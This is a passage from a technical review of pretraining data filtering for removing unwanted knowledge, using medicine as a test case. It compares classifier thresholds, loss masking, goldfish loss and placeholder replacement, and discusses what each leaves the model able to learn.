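| Threshold | Medical tokens flagged | Harmless tokens flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Medical tokens missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 850 | 50 | 94% | 61% | 0.74 | 550 |
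| 0.5 | 1,240 | 260 | 83% | 89% | 0.86 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 1,380 | 1,620 | 46% | 99% | 0.63 | 20 |

The middle threshold has the highest F1 score. Rathi and Radford used the F1 score to choose the threshold for their main experiments because it weights precision and recall equally. But a developer who wants to remove weapons knowledge may care much more about missed tokens than about lost harmless ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the missed tokens from 160 to 20 and reduces the harmless text left for training from 8,340 tokens to 6,980, or about 16%. That might be a good trade despite the much lower F1 score.

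The best threshold also depends on what happens to the flagged text. Glarou and Jaggi used two cutoffs on the same document scores. They removed the highest-scoring documents, which made up 20% of the corpus. They also took examples from the top 5% to train the model against, and doing this with a wrongly chosen document actively damages the model. The 5% cutoff had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of only 0.51. If medical documents are about as long as others, these figures imply that roughly 9% of the corpus is medical, so the 20% filter removes about twice as much text as there is medical text.

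In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed discussion of AI from a corpus to study how it affects model behaviour. They strongly favoured recall because they wanted to be confident that most of the AI-related text was gone. Their keyword filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and they replaced those documents with others from the remaining text. They say such a blunt filter is probably unsuitable for a production model, but their models performed about equally well on tests of general ability.

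F1 scores can also mislead, because they depend on how common the subject is in the test set. Rathi and Radford give their best classifier's accuracy as 0.89, almost the same as its F1 score on web pages. The two can match only if the classifier labels about as many medical tokens correctly as non-medical ones, which suggests that around half the test tokens were medical, a much larger share than in ordinary web text.

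Suppose a classifier catches 90% of medical tokens and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. In a test set of 1,000 tokens, half of them medical, it flags 450 medical tokens and 50 harmless ones, for a precision of 90%. If only 140 of the 1,000 are medical, it flags 126 medical tokens and 86 harmless ones, and precision falls to 59% because the set has fewer medical tokens to catch and more harmless ones to flag by mistake.

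This weakens the case for token filtering a little. In the earlier example of a million tokens, the token filter would wrongly remove about 86,000 harmless tokens instead of 14,000 at 59% precision. That is still only about a third of the number the document filter wrongly removed for a similar level of leakage.

The same effect may explain part of the gap between the two teams' document classifiers. Rathi and Radford's scored 0.941, while Glarou and Jaggi's scored 0.78 on a random sample of FineWeb-Edu, where most documents are not medical. Yet Glarou and Jaggi's classifier would rank a random medical document above a random non-medical one 98% of the time. A developer should therefore estimate precision on a random sample of the actual corpus before choosing a threshold.

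### What labelling errors cost

To measure the effect of labelling errors, Rathi and Radford deliberately made their labels worse. They started with their best classifier's labels and randomly flipped some of them, from medical to non-medical and the reverse. If the classifier's accuracy is *a* and the chance of a flip is *r*, the error rate is

$$e = 1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

Some flips correct a mistake, so the error rate rises by less than the share of labels flipped. With an accuracy of 0.89, the error rate starts at 11%. Flipping 5% of labels raises it to about 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to about 19%. At each level of noise, the researchers trained models of up to 521 million parameters and measured the compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text.

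The slowdown followed a power law, falling steeply at first and then levelling off as the error rate *e* rose. If it were proportional to 1/*e*², for example, an increase in the error rate from 11% to 15% would cut the slowdown by 46%, while an increase from 40% to 44% would cut it by only 17%. Small changes in the error rate therefore matter most when the classifier is already good, and improving a good classifier further could increase the slowdown considerably.

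Random flips are only a rough model of real errors. They let through a little text on every medical topic, whereas a real classifier tends to fail repeatedly on the same kind of text. If the classifier does not recognise the vocabulary of a rare disease, the language model may learn about that disease almost as if there were no filter, even though these misses would barely raise the average error rate.

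Loss on medical text might not show it either. Rathi and Radford used their autoencoder labels to remove unrelated tokens from the evaluation texts, so a medical term that the labels miss could go unfiltered in training and also be left out of the evaluation. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge a similar problem with their web evaluation, because they used the same classifier to filter the training data and sort the evaluation documents. Both teams also used medical exam questions, which do not depend on these labels.

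When better labels are not available, a developer can lower the threshold. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters with loss masking at a range of thresholds. At lower thresholds, the larger models came closer to the ideal of knowing everything except medicine. They explain that a low threshold removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of the harmless text, and a large enough model can learn enough from what remains. However, lowering the threshold also worsened performance on all text, including non-medical text.

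Rathi and Radford conclude that even a bad classifier can be a good filter if the model is large enough, but they varied the threshold of their best classifier. A poor classifier may score some medical tokens so low that a threshold low enough to catch them would also remove a great deal of harmless text. The method also assumes that harmless knowledge is repeated often enough to survive filtering, which is likely for basic biology but less so for a specialised topic that appears mainly beside medical text. Glarou and Jaggi note that selective gradient masking, which confines unwanted knowledge to parameters that developers can later delete, can do better than filtering when labels are imperfect.

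### Relevance is not the same as influence

Relevance to medicine is only a proxy for how much a text affects the model's medical ability. A statistics page that explains false positives could help a model answer a question about cancer screening, even if the page never mentions a disease. A reminder to take a tablet with food is clearly medical, but it probably teaches the model nothing new if the training data already contains many similar ones.

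Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, collect evidence that a text's content often doesn't predict its influence on the model. For example, researchers who trace a model's factual answers back to its training data find influential passages that never state the fact. Rathi and Radford argue that relevance is still a good enough guide to what to remove, citing the size of the drop in medical ability.

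An alternative is to label text by its estimated influence. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) did this for toxic language. Matlin and colleagues report that choosing whole documents by influence worked badly in that study. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model 21% worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity.

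The document scores were affected by common function words and stray influential tokens in harmless text, among other things. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic output, looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens, and penalised the model for learning from the 2% of tokens they selected. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters. The tokens they selected using a 160-million-parameter model also worked for the larger models.

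This is further evidence for working with tokens rather than documents, but it does not show that influence labels are better than relevance labels. Matlin and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the method would beat a token classifier that needs little compute, like Rathi and Radford's, once the compute for estimating influence is included. Influence estimates can also be unreliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which they only weakly predicted what happened when researchers removed the data or changed its weight.

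Yüce and colleagues choose tokens by asking whether a model can forget them without getting worse at anything else. They define the "retain conflict" of token *i* as

$$\kappa_i = \min_{\theta}\left[R(\theta) - R^{*} + \ell_i(\theta) - \ell^{\min}\right]$$

Here *θ* is the model's parameters, *R(θ)* is its loss on the retain set, and *R*\* is the lowest loss it could reach on that set. The forget loss *ℓ<sub>i</sub>(θ)* falls as the model stops predicting token *i*, and *ℓ*<sup>min</sup> is its lowest possible value. If the conflict is close to zero, some version of the model can forget the token and still do well on everything else. The conflict should be low for an invented author's birthplace and high for the word "the".

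Calculating this exactly would require optimising the whole model separately for every token. Yüce and colleagues instead train a simple linear scorer during unlearning, and the tokens it selected matched the true target phrases better than those selected by earlier methods. The scorer needs a trained model and an existing forget set, so it cannot label a pretraining corpus as it stands. But its definition of a good target accounts for collateral damage, whereas Rathi and Radford's classifier only identifies medical tokens.

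### Removing text about particular groups

Filtering errors can also affect some groups more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also worsened the underrepresentation in the data of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

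*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, examined four pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Two filters are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, and the other two are classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The researchers compared how often each filter flagged sentences about different groups, among sentences that at least one of the four had flagged.

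The list of sexual vocabulary showed the clearest bias. It flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 61% of the sentences mentioning women, 47% of those mentioning men, and 99% of those mentioning people or places linked to Central America. These percentages do not apply to web text in general, because the sample contained only sentences that a filter had already flagged.

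Stranisci and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that all the filters flag marginalised groups too often. The slur list flagged 3.5% of sentences about transgender people, compared with 5.7% of those about cisgender people. The two classifiers flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of the Central American sentences. The safety models that screen a deployed chatbot's messages showed many of the same biases as the sexual word list. Among the pretraining filters, however, the problem was largely limited to the sexual word list, which flags any sentence containing a listed word, regardless of context.

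Two annotators also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included extra cases in which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate how much of all filtered text is harmless. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately. A toxicity classifier had flagged one sentence they wanted to keep, a purely medical description of how to examine a wart by scraping off a little skin.

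These audits cover filters for toxic and sexual language, not filters for a subject such as medicine. A medical filter could still have uneven effects, because people write about some groups, such as disabled people or people living with HIV, largely in medical terms. A developer could check for this by running the classifier on similar biographies of people from different groups and comparing how much text it flags in each group. Token filtering should do less damage than document filtering, since it can remove the clinical details from a biography and keep the rest.

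## How loss masking works and what it leaves behind

Loss masking leaves flagged tokens in the text but never trains the model to predict them. Once the tokens are flagged, implementing this takes only a few lines of code, but the effects on what the model learns are harder to work out.

### The masked loss

The ordinary loss averages the model's error over all *N* tokens of a text. To mask it, the program gives each target token a weight *m<sub>i</sub>*, which is 0 if the token is flagged and 1 if it is not:

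$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

The divisor *Z* can be the number of all tokens, *N*, or the number of unmasked tokens, *M*, which is the sum of the weights. Suppose a text has seven targets, one of them flagged, and the model's loss on each of the other six is 2. Dividing by *M* gives 12/6, or 2, which is the model's average loss on the tokens it is meant to learn. Dividing by *N* gives 12/7, or about 1.71, which makes the model look better only because the flagged token adds nothing to the total loss but still counts in the divisor.

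The divisor also affects how much each retained token counts. Dividing by *N* counts them all equally, while dividing by *M* gives a retained token more weight when many of its neighbours are flagged. If the program averages the loss over one stretch of text at a time, a retained token in a stretch that is 60% medical counts about 2.4 times as much as one in a stretch that is 5% medical. This may help the model keep the biology that appears beside medicine, but it also gives extra weight to medical tokens that the classifier missed, which tend to be in the same stretches.

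The difference mostly disappears if the program averages over a large batch of mixed documents. Rathi and Radford trained on batches of about 328,000 tokens (160 stretches of 2,048), and the flagged share would not vary much between batches of that size. A program that divides by *M* also needs a rule for stretches in which every token is flagged, because *M* is then zero.

Published methods combine the per-token losses differently. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) divide the summed loss by the number of unmasked tokens. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) sum the losses without dividing.

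### One sentence, word by word

Take the sentence "the nurse rinsed the catheter under the tap". Assume that each word is one token and that the classifier flags only "catheter". The sentence gives the model seven predictions to make:

| Word just read | Word to predict | Weight | What happens to "catheter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | nurse | 1 | Wrong answer, so training makes it slightly less likely |
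| nurse | rinsed | 1 | Wrong answer, slightly less likely |
| rinsed | the | 1 | Wrong answer, slightly less likely |
| the | catheter | 0 | Right answer, but the program ignores this prediction |
| catheter | under | 1 | Just read, so training adjusts how the model represents it |
| under | the | 1 | Still in the context, so training can adjust it again |
| the | tap | 1 | Still in the context, so training can adjust it again |

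(In the last three rows "catheter" is also a wrong answer, so training makes it less likely there too.)

The zero weight goes on the row where the model must predict "catheter", not the row where it has just read it. This is easy to get wrong in code, because training programs store the targets as a copy of the text shifted by one place. If the shift is wrong, the program will train the model to predict "catheter" and skip the next word, "under", instead.

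Masking saves almost no compute. Later words depend on "catheter", so the model must still process it in the forward pass, and the backward pass must still run through it. The program can skip only scoring the vocabulary at the masked position.

### What the model still learns from reading a masked word

The results in this section and the next are derived from the loss formula and the model's structure, not from experiments.

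A language model first looks up each word in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers. Each layer then turns that list into a new one, called a hidden state, using a mechanism called attention to draw on the hidden states of earlier words. The model can therefore use what it has computed about "catheter" when it predicts "tap".

Let *e<sub>j</sub>* be the embedding of the word at position *j*. The gradient, which tells the optimiser how to adjust that embedding, is

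$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{masked}}}{\partial e_j} = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i>j} m_i\,\frac{\partial \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})}{\partial e_j}$$

The sum covers only positions after word *j*, because the model makes its earlier predictions before it reads that word. It therefore excludes the word's own weight, *m<sub>j</sub>*. This means that only flags on the words after "catheter", not the flag on "catheter" itself, directly affect how the model learns to read "catheter".

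In the example, the words after "catheter" are "under the tap", and none of them are flagged. Catheters are more likely to be rinsed under a tap than dogs or cars are, so the model predicts "tap" better if its representation of "catheter" includes something like "small washable object", and training will push the representation in that direction. Other sentences would add that catheters are handled by nurses, come in sterile packets and are uncomfortable for patients, as long as the words that convey this are unflagged.

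The clinical details are in sentences such as "the catheter drains urine from the bladder", where a good classifier would flag most of the words, leaving the model little or no training signal. Masking a whole document has the same effect as dropping it. The model can still learn about medical words, mostly from the ordinary words around them, in mixed text rather than textbooks. This is a good reason to flag whole phrases, as Rathi and Radford's labelling does, and not just technical terms.

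Rathi and Radford expected something like this. They warn that although masking gives the model coherent text to read, it may also let the model form meaningful representations of the flagged tokens. In support, they cite Treutlein and colleagues, who found that language models can infer a hidden fact from hints scattered across different training documents.

### What happens when the model tries to write a masked word

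To choose the next word, the model gives each word *v* in its vocabulary a score, *z<sub>v</sub>*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the right answer is *t*, the gradient of the loss for each score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} p_v - 1 & \text{if } v = t \\ p_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training moves each score against its gradient. The score of the correct word rises, and every other word's score falls in proportion to the probability the model gave that word. If the correct word is "under" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2 and "catheter" 0.001, the gradient is −0.8 for "under" and 0.001 for "catheter". This lowers the score of "catheter" only slightly, but a similar reduction occurs at every unmasked position in the corpus.

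In ordinary training, upward pushes from the cases where "catheter" is the right answer balance these downward pushes. Masking removes the upward pushes, so a word that is always flagged can only become less likely, even though the program never penalises the model for predicting it in the right place.

The result of this process has a simple form. In any context *c*, a model with enough capacity and data minimises the masked loss by learning

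$$p(v \mid c) = P(v \mid c,\ \text{the next token is not flagged})$$

Suppose "the nurse rinsed the" appears 100 times in a corpus, followed by "catheter" 50 times, "cup" 30 times and "tray" 20 times. An unfiltered model learns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the classifier flags every "catheter", a masked model learns 0% for "catheter", 60% for "cup" and 40% for "tray". It learns to continue with an ordinary word that fits, rather than learning that a word is missing.

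If the classifier misses 5 of the 50, a recall of 90%, the model learns "catheter" with a probability of 5/55, or about 9%, instead of 50%. A fairly small number of misses therefore preserves a good part of the original probability. Words with several meanings raise a similar problem. The classifier doesn't flag "virus" in text about computers, so the model learns to write it there, and some of that ability may carry over to medical text.

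These pushes make masking look more effective when removal is measured by loss on medical text. If the probability of "catheter" in its proper place falls from 1% to 0.01%, the loss on that word doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, even if the model has lost no knowledge about catheters and has only become less likely to write the word.

Some models, including the original GPT-2, use the same table of numbers to represent input words and to score possible next words. In these models, the downward pushes on a flagged word's score also change how the model represents that word as input, so the two effects are harder to separate.

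### Toxic text that a model can recognise but rarely writes

Wang and colleagues want to keep the knowledge that masking leaves behind. Their goal is a model that can recognise toxic language, for instance to moderate a forum, but does not produce it. Removing toxic text from the training data makes the model worse at recognising it, so their method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), keeps the risky tokens in the text and changes the loss on them.

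SLUNG has two versions. Masked SLUNG is the loss masking described above. Unlikelihood SLUNG replaces the ordinary loss on a flagged token with −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. This penalty is about 0.01 when *p* is 1% and 2.3 when *p* is 90%, so the model learns to avoid the token where it would otherwise use it. The gradient with respect to the token's score is *p*, the same as for any wrong token under the ordinary loss, but the penalty applies where the flagged token belongs and *p* is likely to be high.

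Wang and colleagues tested both on OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about a billion parameters. They took a checkpoint saved near the end of pretraining and repeated the last 1,020 steps, or about 4 billion tokens. The original training data had been filtered for toxicity, so the model had seen little toxic text. For the repeated steps, the researchers replaced some of the documents with Reddit posts that failed the same filter, which made up about 212 million tokens, or 5% of the total.

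A classifier scored every sentence in the posts as harmless (about 97 million tokens), possibly toxic (81 million) or definitely toxic (34 million). Masked SLUNG masked both the possibly and definitely toxic sentences. Unlikelihood SLUNG penalised only the definitely toxic ones, because penalising the possibly toxic ones too made the model slightly worse. The likely reason is that penalising a harmless sentence by mistake teaches the model to avoid normal language, while masking it only wastes the sentence.

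The researchers compared these models with three others:

- the original OLMo 1B, which saw none of the Reddit posts;
- a "toxic baseline", trained on all the posts with the ordinary loss;
- a "low-risk baseline", trained only on the harmless sentences from the posts.

To measure how much toxic text each model generated, the researchers had it continue 2,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic language and scored the results with Perspective API, an automated toxicity rater. To measure recognition of toxic text, they trained probes on the model's final hidden states to separate toxic from harmless comments, using 8,000 comments for training and 2,000 for testing. They trained each model three times.

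The toxic baseline wrote by far the most toxic text. The original model wrote the least but was the worst at recognising toxic text. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxic comments better than the toxic baseline did and wrote much less toxic text. The same pattern held after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions.

The low-risk baseline is the most useful comparison for anyone who wants to remove content. It learned to predict the same kind of harmless Reddit sentences as the masked model, but without the toxic sentences around them. It recognised toxicity no better than the original model, so the masked model's improvement seems to come from seeing the toxic sentences as context, as the derivation predicts.

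Masking did little damage to the model's other abilities. Perplexity on ordinary text was between 10.82 and 10.83 for every model trained on Reddit posts. On unseen, harmless Reddit posts, it was 17.14 for Masked SLUNG, 17.19 for the low-risk baseline and 17.91 for Unlikelihood SLUNG. The unlikelihood penalty apparently made that model worse at writing anything that resembled Reddit, including harmless posts.

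In a further test, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens, training each model once on a billion tokens in total. With more toxic text, masked models became better at recognising toxicity. They also wrote somewhat more toxic text, but the increase was much smaller than with ordinary training.

These results may not fully transfer to medicine. Toxic posts consist mostly of common words, and OLMo had already learned English well when the masking started. A model trained from scratch with masked medical text has to learn what the medical words mean from the unflagged words around them. Wang and colleagues leave training from scratch to future work. A probe also shows only that information is present in the hidden states, not that the model would use it in an answer.

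### Facts about people the model does not name

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a masked model can answer questions. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, so the model could not have learned the facts beforehand. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone for three passes, flagging only the authors' names, and asked it the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each response was fully correct or at least contained some correct information not in the question.

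| Training | Responses with an author's name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original OLMo 1B) | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model often copied names from the question into its answer. The masked model almost never did, though nothing in its training directly penalised the names. When asked what the invented writer Roshni Rahman was best known for, it replied that "she" was best known for a particular genre of novel. The earlier formula predicts that the model will use an unflagged word that fits where a name would normally go.

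Masking kept about 70% of the improvement in fully correct answers that ordinary training produced. The model had learned to connect a name it was never trained to write with the facts that followed it. This is useful if the aim is to discuss a copyrighted character without reproducing the text, but a problem if the aim is to keep the model ignorant.

The leak from a medical filter should be smaller than this, because Wang and colleagues left all the facts unflagged. A filter that flags "drains urine from the bladder" as well as "catheter" leaves the model much less to connect with the word. But a filter that mainly recognises technical terms could produce a result close to the TOFU one, where the model does not name a drug but can describe what it does when a user names it. The experiment tested only questions that contained the name and had the facts as their answer. The accuracy figures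 are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers checked the judge against their own ratings on only 15 responses.

### Masking to prevent memorisation

Researchers used loss masking to reduce verbatim memorisation before anyone applied it to medical knowledge. In 2024, Hans and colleagues introduced the goldfish loss, which masks tokens regardless of their content, one in four in their main setting. The model is not trained to predict the masked tokens in a passage, so when it generates the passage it has to predict them without having memorised them, and one wrong token usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

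They illustrate this with a hypothetical model that has memorised a passage and predicts each next token correctly with a probability of 0.999. It would recite 256 tokens without an error 77% of the time. If training masks one token in three, and the model can guess the masked tokens with a probability of 0.95, the chance of an error-free recital drops to about 1%.

The mask must be the same every time a passage appears. If it were random, a model that saw the passage often enough would be trained to predict every token. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. They hash the 13 tokens before each target token and mask the target if the number is in the lowest quarter of the range.

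In an extreme test, Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, was trained for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss. In a more realistic test, a 1.1-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times. When one token in three or four was masked, the model recited the passages hardly better than a model that had never been trained on them. Most of its attempts went wrong at a masked token.

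The model still learned what the articles contained. Hans and colleagues also compared the meaning of the model's continuations with that of the original text. The model scored 75% after goldfish training and 97% after ordinary training, while a model that had not seen the text scored 5%. An outsider who already had a copy of a passage could usually tell whether the model had trained on it. The model learns most of the content from the unmasked three quarters of the text, so to remove a subject, the mask has to cover the tokens that convey it.

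The price of masking is wasted training text. Because a masked token teaches the model nothing as a target, the model has to read more text to get the same practice:

$$\text{input tokens} = \frac{\text{tokens trained on}}{1 - \text{masked share}}$$

If a quarter of the tokens are masked, a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to train on 20 billion. When Hans and colleagues trained both models on the same number of unmasked tokens, the final losses were nearly identical. For a subject filter that flags 14% of tokens, as in the earlier worked example, the same calculation gives about 23.3 billion tokens.

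### Goldfish loss in a large model

The largest test of goldfish masking so far is Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training both on 15 trillion tokens. They masked only 2% of tokens and based the hash on the previous 50 tokens instead of 13. At that rate, a model would have to read 20.4 billion tokens to train on 20 billion, only about 2% more.

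To test for memorisation, the researchers added passages from old books to the training data, repeating each between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the models the start of each passage and used Rouge-L to measure how much of the next 500 tokens matched the original. Unrelated texts score about 0.18 because they share common words. Both models also scored about 0.18, even on passages that appeared 128 times. Some of the first outputs were repetitive, which could have lowered the scores artificially, so the researchers repeated the test with a more varied way of choosing words and got the same result.

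An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had a very different result. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models on 83 billion tokens that also included book passages repeated up to 128 times. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, their 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 without an error for 248 of the 500 most repeated passages. Masking probably accounts for much of the difference, but not necessarily all, because Apertus trained on about 180 times as much text, which made the repeated passages a far smaller share of its training data.

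The goldfish mask failed on a few famous texts. Out of 10,672 test passages, 22 had a Rouge-L score of at least 0.7, and all came from works such as the Bible, the US Constitution, Shakespeare's plays and Keats's poems. Copies of these texts across the web differ slightly. A different line break is enough to change the hash, so the program masks different tokens in each copy, and the model can learn the whole passage from the copies together.

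A subject filter has a similar weakness. Its classifier uses context, so it may flag a fact on one page and miss it on another, and the model can learn the fact from the second page. The more often a fact appears, the more chances the classifier has to miss it.

Apertus shows that masking individual tokens is practical in a model of 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues calculated the mask while loading the data rather than during the training step. They used a hash, which needs almost no compute. Filtering out a subject would need more, because a classifier would have to be run on the whole corpus. Apertus also does not show how well masking would remove a subject from a model of that size.

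### Starting the mask late

Running a classifier over a whole corpus takes compute, so a developer might prefer to filter only the last part of pretraining. Rathi and Radford tested this by training models of up to 521 million parameters and starting the loss mask at different points in training. They measured the compute slowdown on medical text for each starting point.

Delaying the mask until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a slowdown of 100 from masking at the start would drop to about 10. Longer delays weakened it further, and Rathi and Radford describe filtering only near the end as exponentially worse than filtering throughout.

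The derivations suggest that this is because masking stops the model from being trained to predict flagged words but doesn't undo its earlier training on them. After a late start, the model can lose its medical knowledge only through the small downward pushes on flagged words and through ordinary forgetting as it trains on other text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model in the test would have trained on about 4 billion unfiltered tokens before masking started.

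Wang and colleagues got good results by masking only during the last stretch of training, but the toxic posts in their experiment first appeared in that stretch. It is important for the mask to be in place when the unwanted text first appears. A developer who adds specialist material late in pretraining could mask it then, if the earlier text contained little on the subject.

Apertus offers weak evidence that early text matters for memorisation as well. Among the passages the models remembered best, those from the first 9 trillion tokens of training were more strongly memorised than those from the next 3 trillion. Hernández-Cano and colleagues caution that the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Hans and colleagues suggest that developers could exclude less text from the loss by using the goldfish loss only late in training or on high-risk documents. Rathi and Radford's result is a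 strong argument against waiting until late in training to start removing a subject.

No one has repeated the timing experiment with larger models or with placeholder replacement. The experiment measured loss on medical text, which favours masking, but this matters less when every model compared uses the same method.

### Adding the content back for trusted users

For dual-use subjects, Rathi and Radford suggest that a company with private weights could offer the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Training two models from scratch would roughly double the cost. They argue that the company could instead train the missing content back into a copy of the filtered model, because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training.

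The timing experiment supports this only indirectly. It trained models on unfiltered text first and masked text afterwards, and adding content back reverses that order. It does show that a model can learn a lot about a subject from part of a training run. If that is also true late in training, when the model already handles language well, the company would need only a fraction of the original compute to add the content back. Rathi and Radford's attempts to fine-tune filtered models on medical text are a more direct test, although they designed those attempts to imitate an attack.

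The experiment more clearly supports training the filtered model first and making the trusted version from a copy. If a company instead trained the full model first and then masked the subject to make a public version, the masking would start very late, and the public version would keep most of its knowledge of the subject.

Loss masking makes it fairly convenient to restore the removed content. The flagged text is still in the training data, so the company can set its loss weights back to 1 and continue training on those documents. The model has also learned something about how to read the flagged words, which should help it learn to use them. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, masked content took less retraining to restore than content replaced with placeholders.

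That convenience also helps an attacker who has the weights. Rathi and Radford expect retraining to be affordable for the developer but quite expensive for an adversary, who would have to collect suitable text and pay for the compute. If the developer publishes the weights, only that cost stops others from making their own version of the trusted model.

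## How placeholder replacement works and what it costs

Loss masking leaves flagged words in the model's input, where the model can still learn a good deal from them. Placeholder replacement prevents this by removing the words from the text. In the version that Rathi and Radford tested, the training program replaces each flagged token with a special "hidden" token and also masks the loss there. The gaps make the remaining text harder to follow, and the surrounding words can still reveal part of what was removed.

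### The same sentence with a gap

Take "the nurse rinsed the catheter under the tap" again, with only "catheter" flagged. The model now reads "the nurse rinsed the BLANK under the tap", where BLANK stands for the hidden token *h*. If *t<sub>j</sub>* is the original token at position *j* and *m<sub>j</sub>* is its loss weight (0 if flagged, 1 if not), the model reads

$$x_j = \begin{cases} t_j & \text{if } m_j = 1 \\ h & \text{if } m_j = 0 \end{cases}$$

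The loss is the same masked loss as before, except that the model predicts each word from the altered text. It still makes seven predictions, and the program still ignores the one where the right answer is "catheter". But the model must now predict the last three words, "under", "the" and "tap", from text that no longer contains "catheter".

This changes what the model learns about the word itself. Every occurrence of a word shares one embedding, so the gradient for that embedding is a sum over all the places where the model reads the word. For a word *w* with embedding *E<sub>w</sub>*,

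$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_w} = \sum_{j\,:\,t_j = w,\ m_j = 1} g_j$$

where *g<sub>j</sub>* is the effect that reading the word at position *j* has on all the later predictions that count. (The formula assumes a model that keeps separate tables for reading and writing words.) Under loss masking the sum covers every occurrence of the word. Under placeholder replacement it covers only the ones that the classifier missed, and the same is true of the hidden states that the model builds from the word.

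| Occurrence of "catheter" | Trains the model to write it | Trains the model to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, loss masking | No | Yes |
| Flagged, placeholder replacement | No | No |
| Missed, either method | Yes | Yes |

If "catheter" occurs 50 times and the classifier flags 45 of them, the model can learn to process the word as input from all 50 occurrences under loss masking, but from only five under placeholder replacement. Rathi and Radford describe placeholder replacement as trading coherent context for complete removal, but it removes only the tokens the classifier flags, and their classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens.

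If the classifier catches every occurrence, the embedding of "catheter" is never trained. It stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the optimiser applies weight decay (a slight shrinking of the parameters at every step) to the embedding table. The updates that would have shaped it go to the embedding of BLANK instead. But BLANK also replaces every drug, symptom and surgical tool in the corpus, so its embedding can capture little more than "something medical was here". The hidden state at that position can be more specific because the model also uses the preceding words to compute it. For example, it can represent an object that a nurse has just rinsed.

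The model learns to write much the same text as it does under loss masking. After "the nurse rinsed the", for example, it continues with an ordinary object such as a cup.

### When a user types the missing word

After training, users' questions contain the real words instead of BLANK, so the model has to interpret words that rarely appeared in its training data.

This is less clear-cut for rare words, because a tokenizer usually splits them into several pieces that also occur in ordinary words, so the model still trains on those pieces in non-medical text. Common words that also have a non-medical meaning cause a similar effect, because the classifier leaves their non-medical uses in place.

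Rathi and Radford show how their 1.8-billion-parameter models answered five randomly chosen health questions. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with placeholders described it as the formation of a larger or more complex cell, then kept repeating "cell division". The model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food.

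Two other answers suggest that the replacement model relies on the meanings words have in the unflagged text. Its answer about how to distinguish a cold from Covid described a cold as "a lack of heat", usually below 10°C. When asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, it generated text about therapy that helps people overcome their symptoms and about the need for empathy. The researchers did not define psychiatry and psychology as medical, so the unflagged text probably uses "therapy" mostly to mean talking to a therapist.

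Five answers are far too few to compare the methods, and the models trained with document filtering and loss masking also interpreted "cold" as temperature. None of the printed answers contains the hidden token, and masking the loss on that token should keep the model from producing it.

### What a gap gives away

A placeholder hides a word but not the fact that a word is missing. How much the reader can infer about it depends on the surrounding text. Compare two sentences:

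- "After months at sea without fresh fruit, the sailors developed BLANK."
- "The captain died of BLANK at forty."

Anyone who knows some medicine will fill the first gap with "scurvy". Hundreds of diseases would fit the second.

One way to measure the leak is to count how far the context narrows the options:

$$\text{leak in bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{options before reading the context}}{\text{options after reading it}}$$

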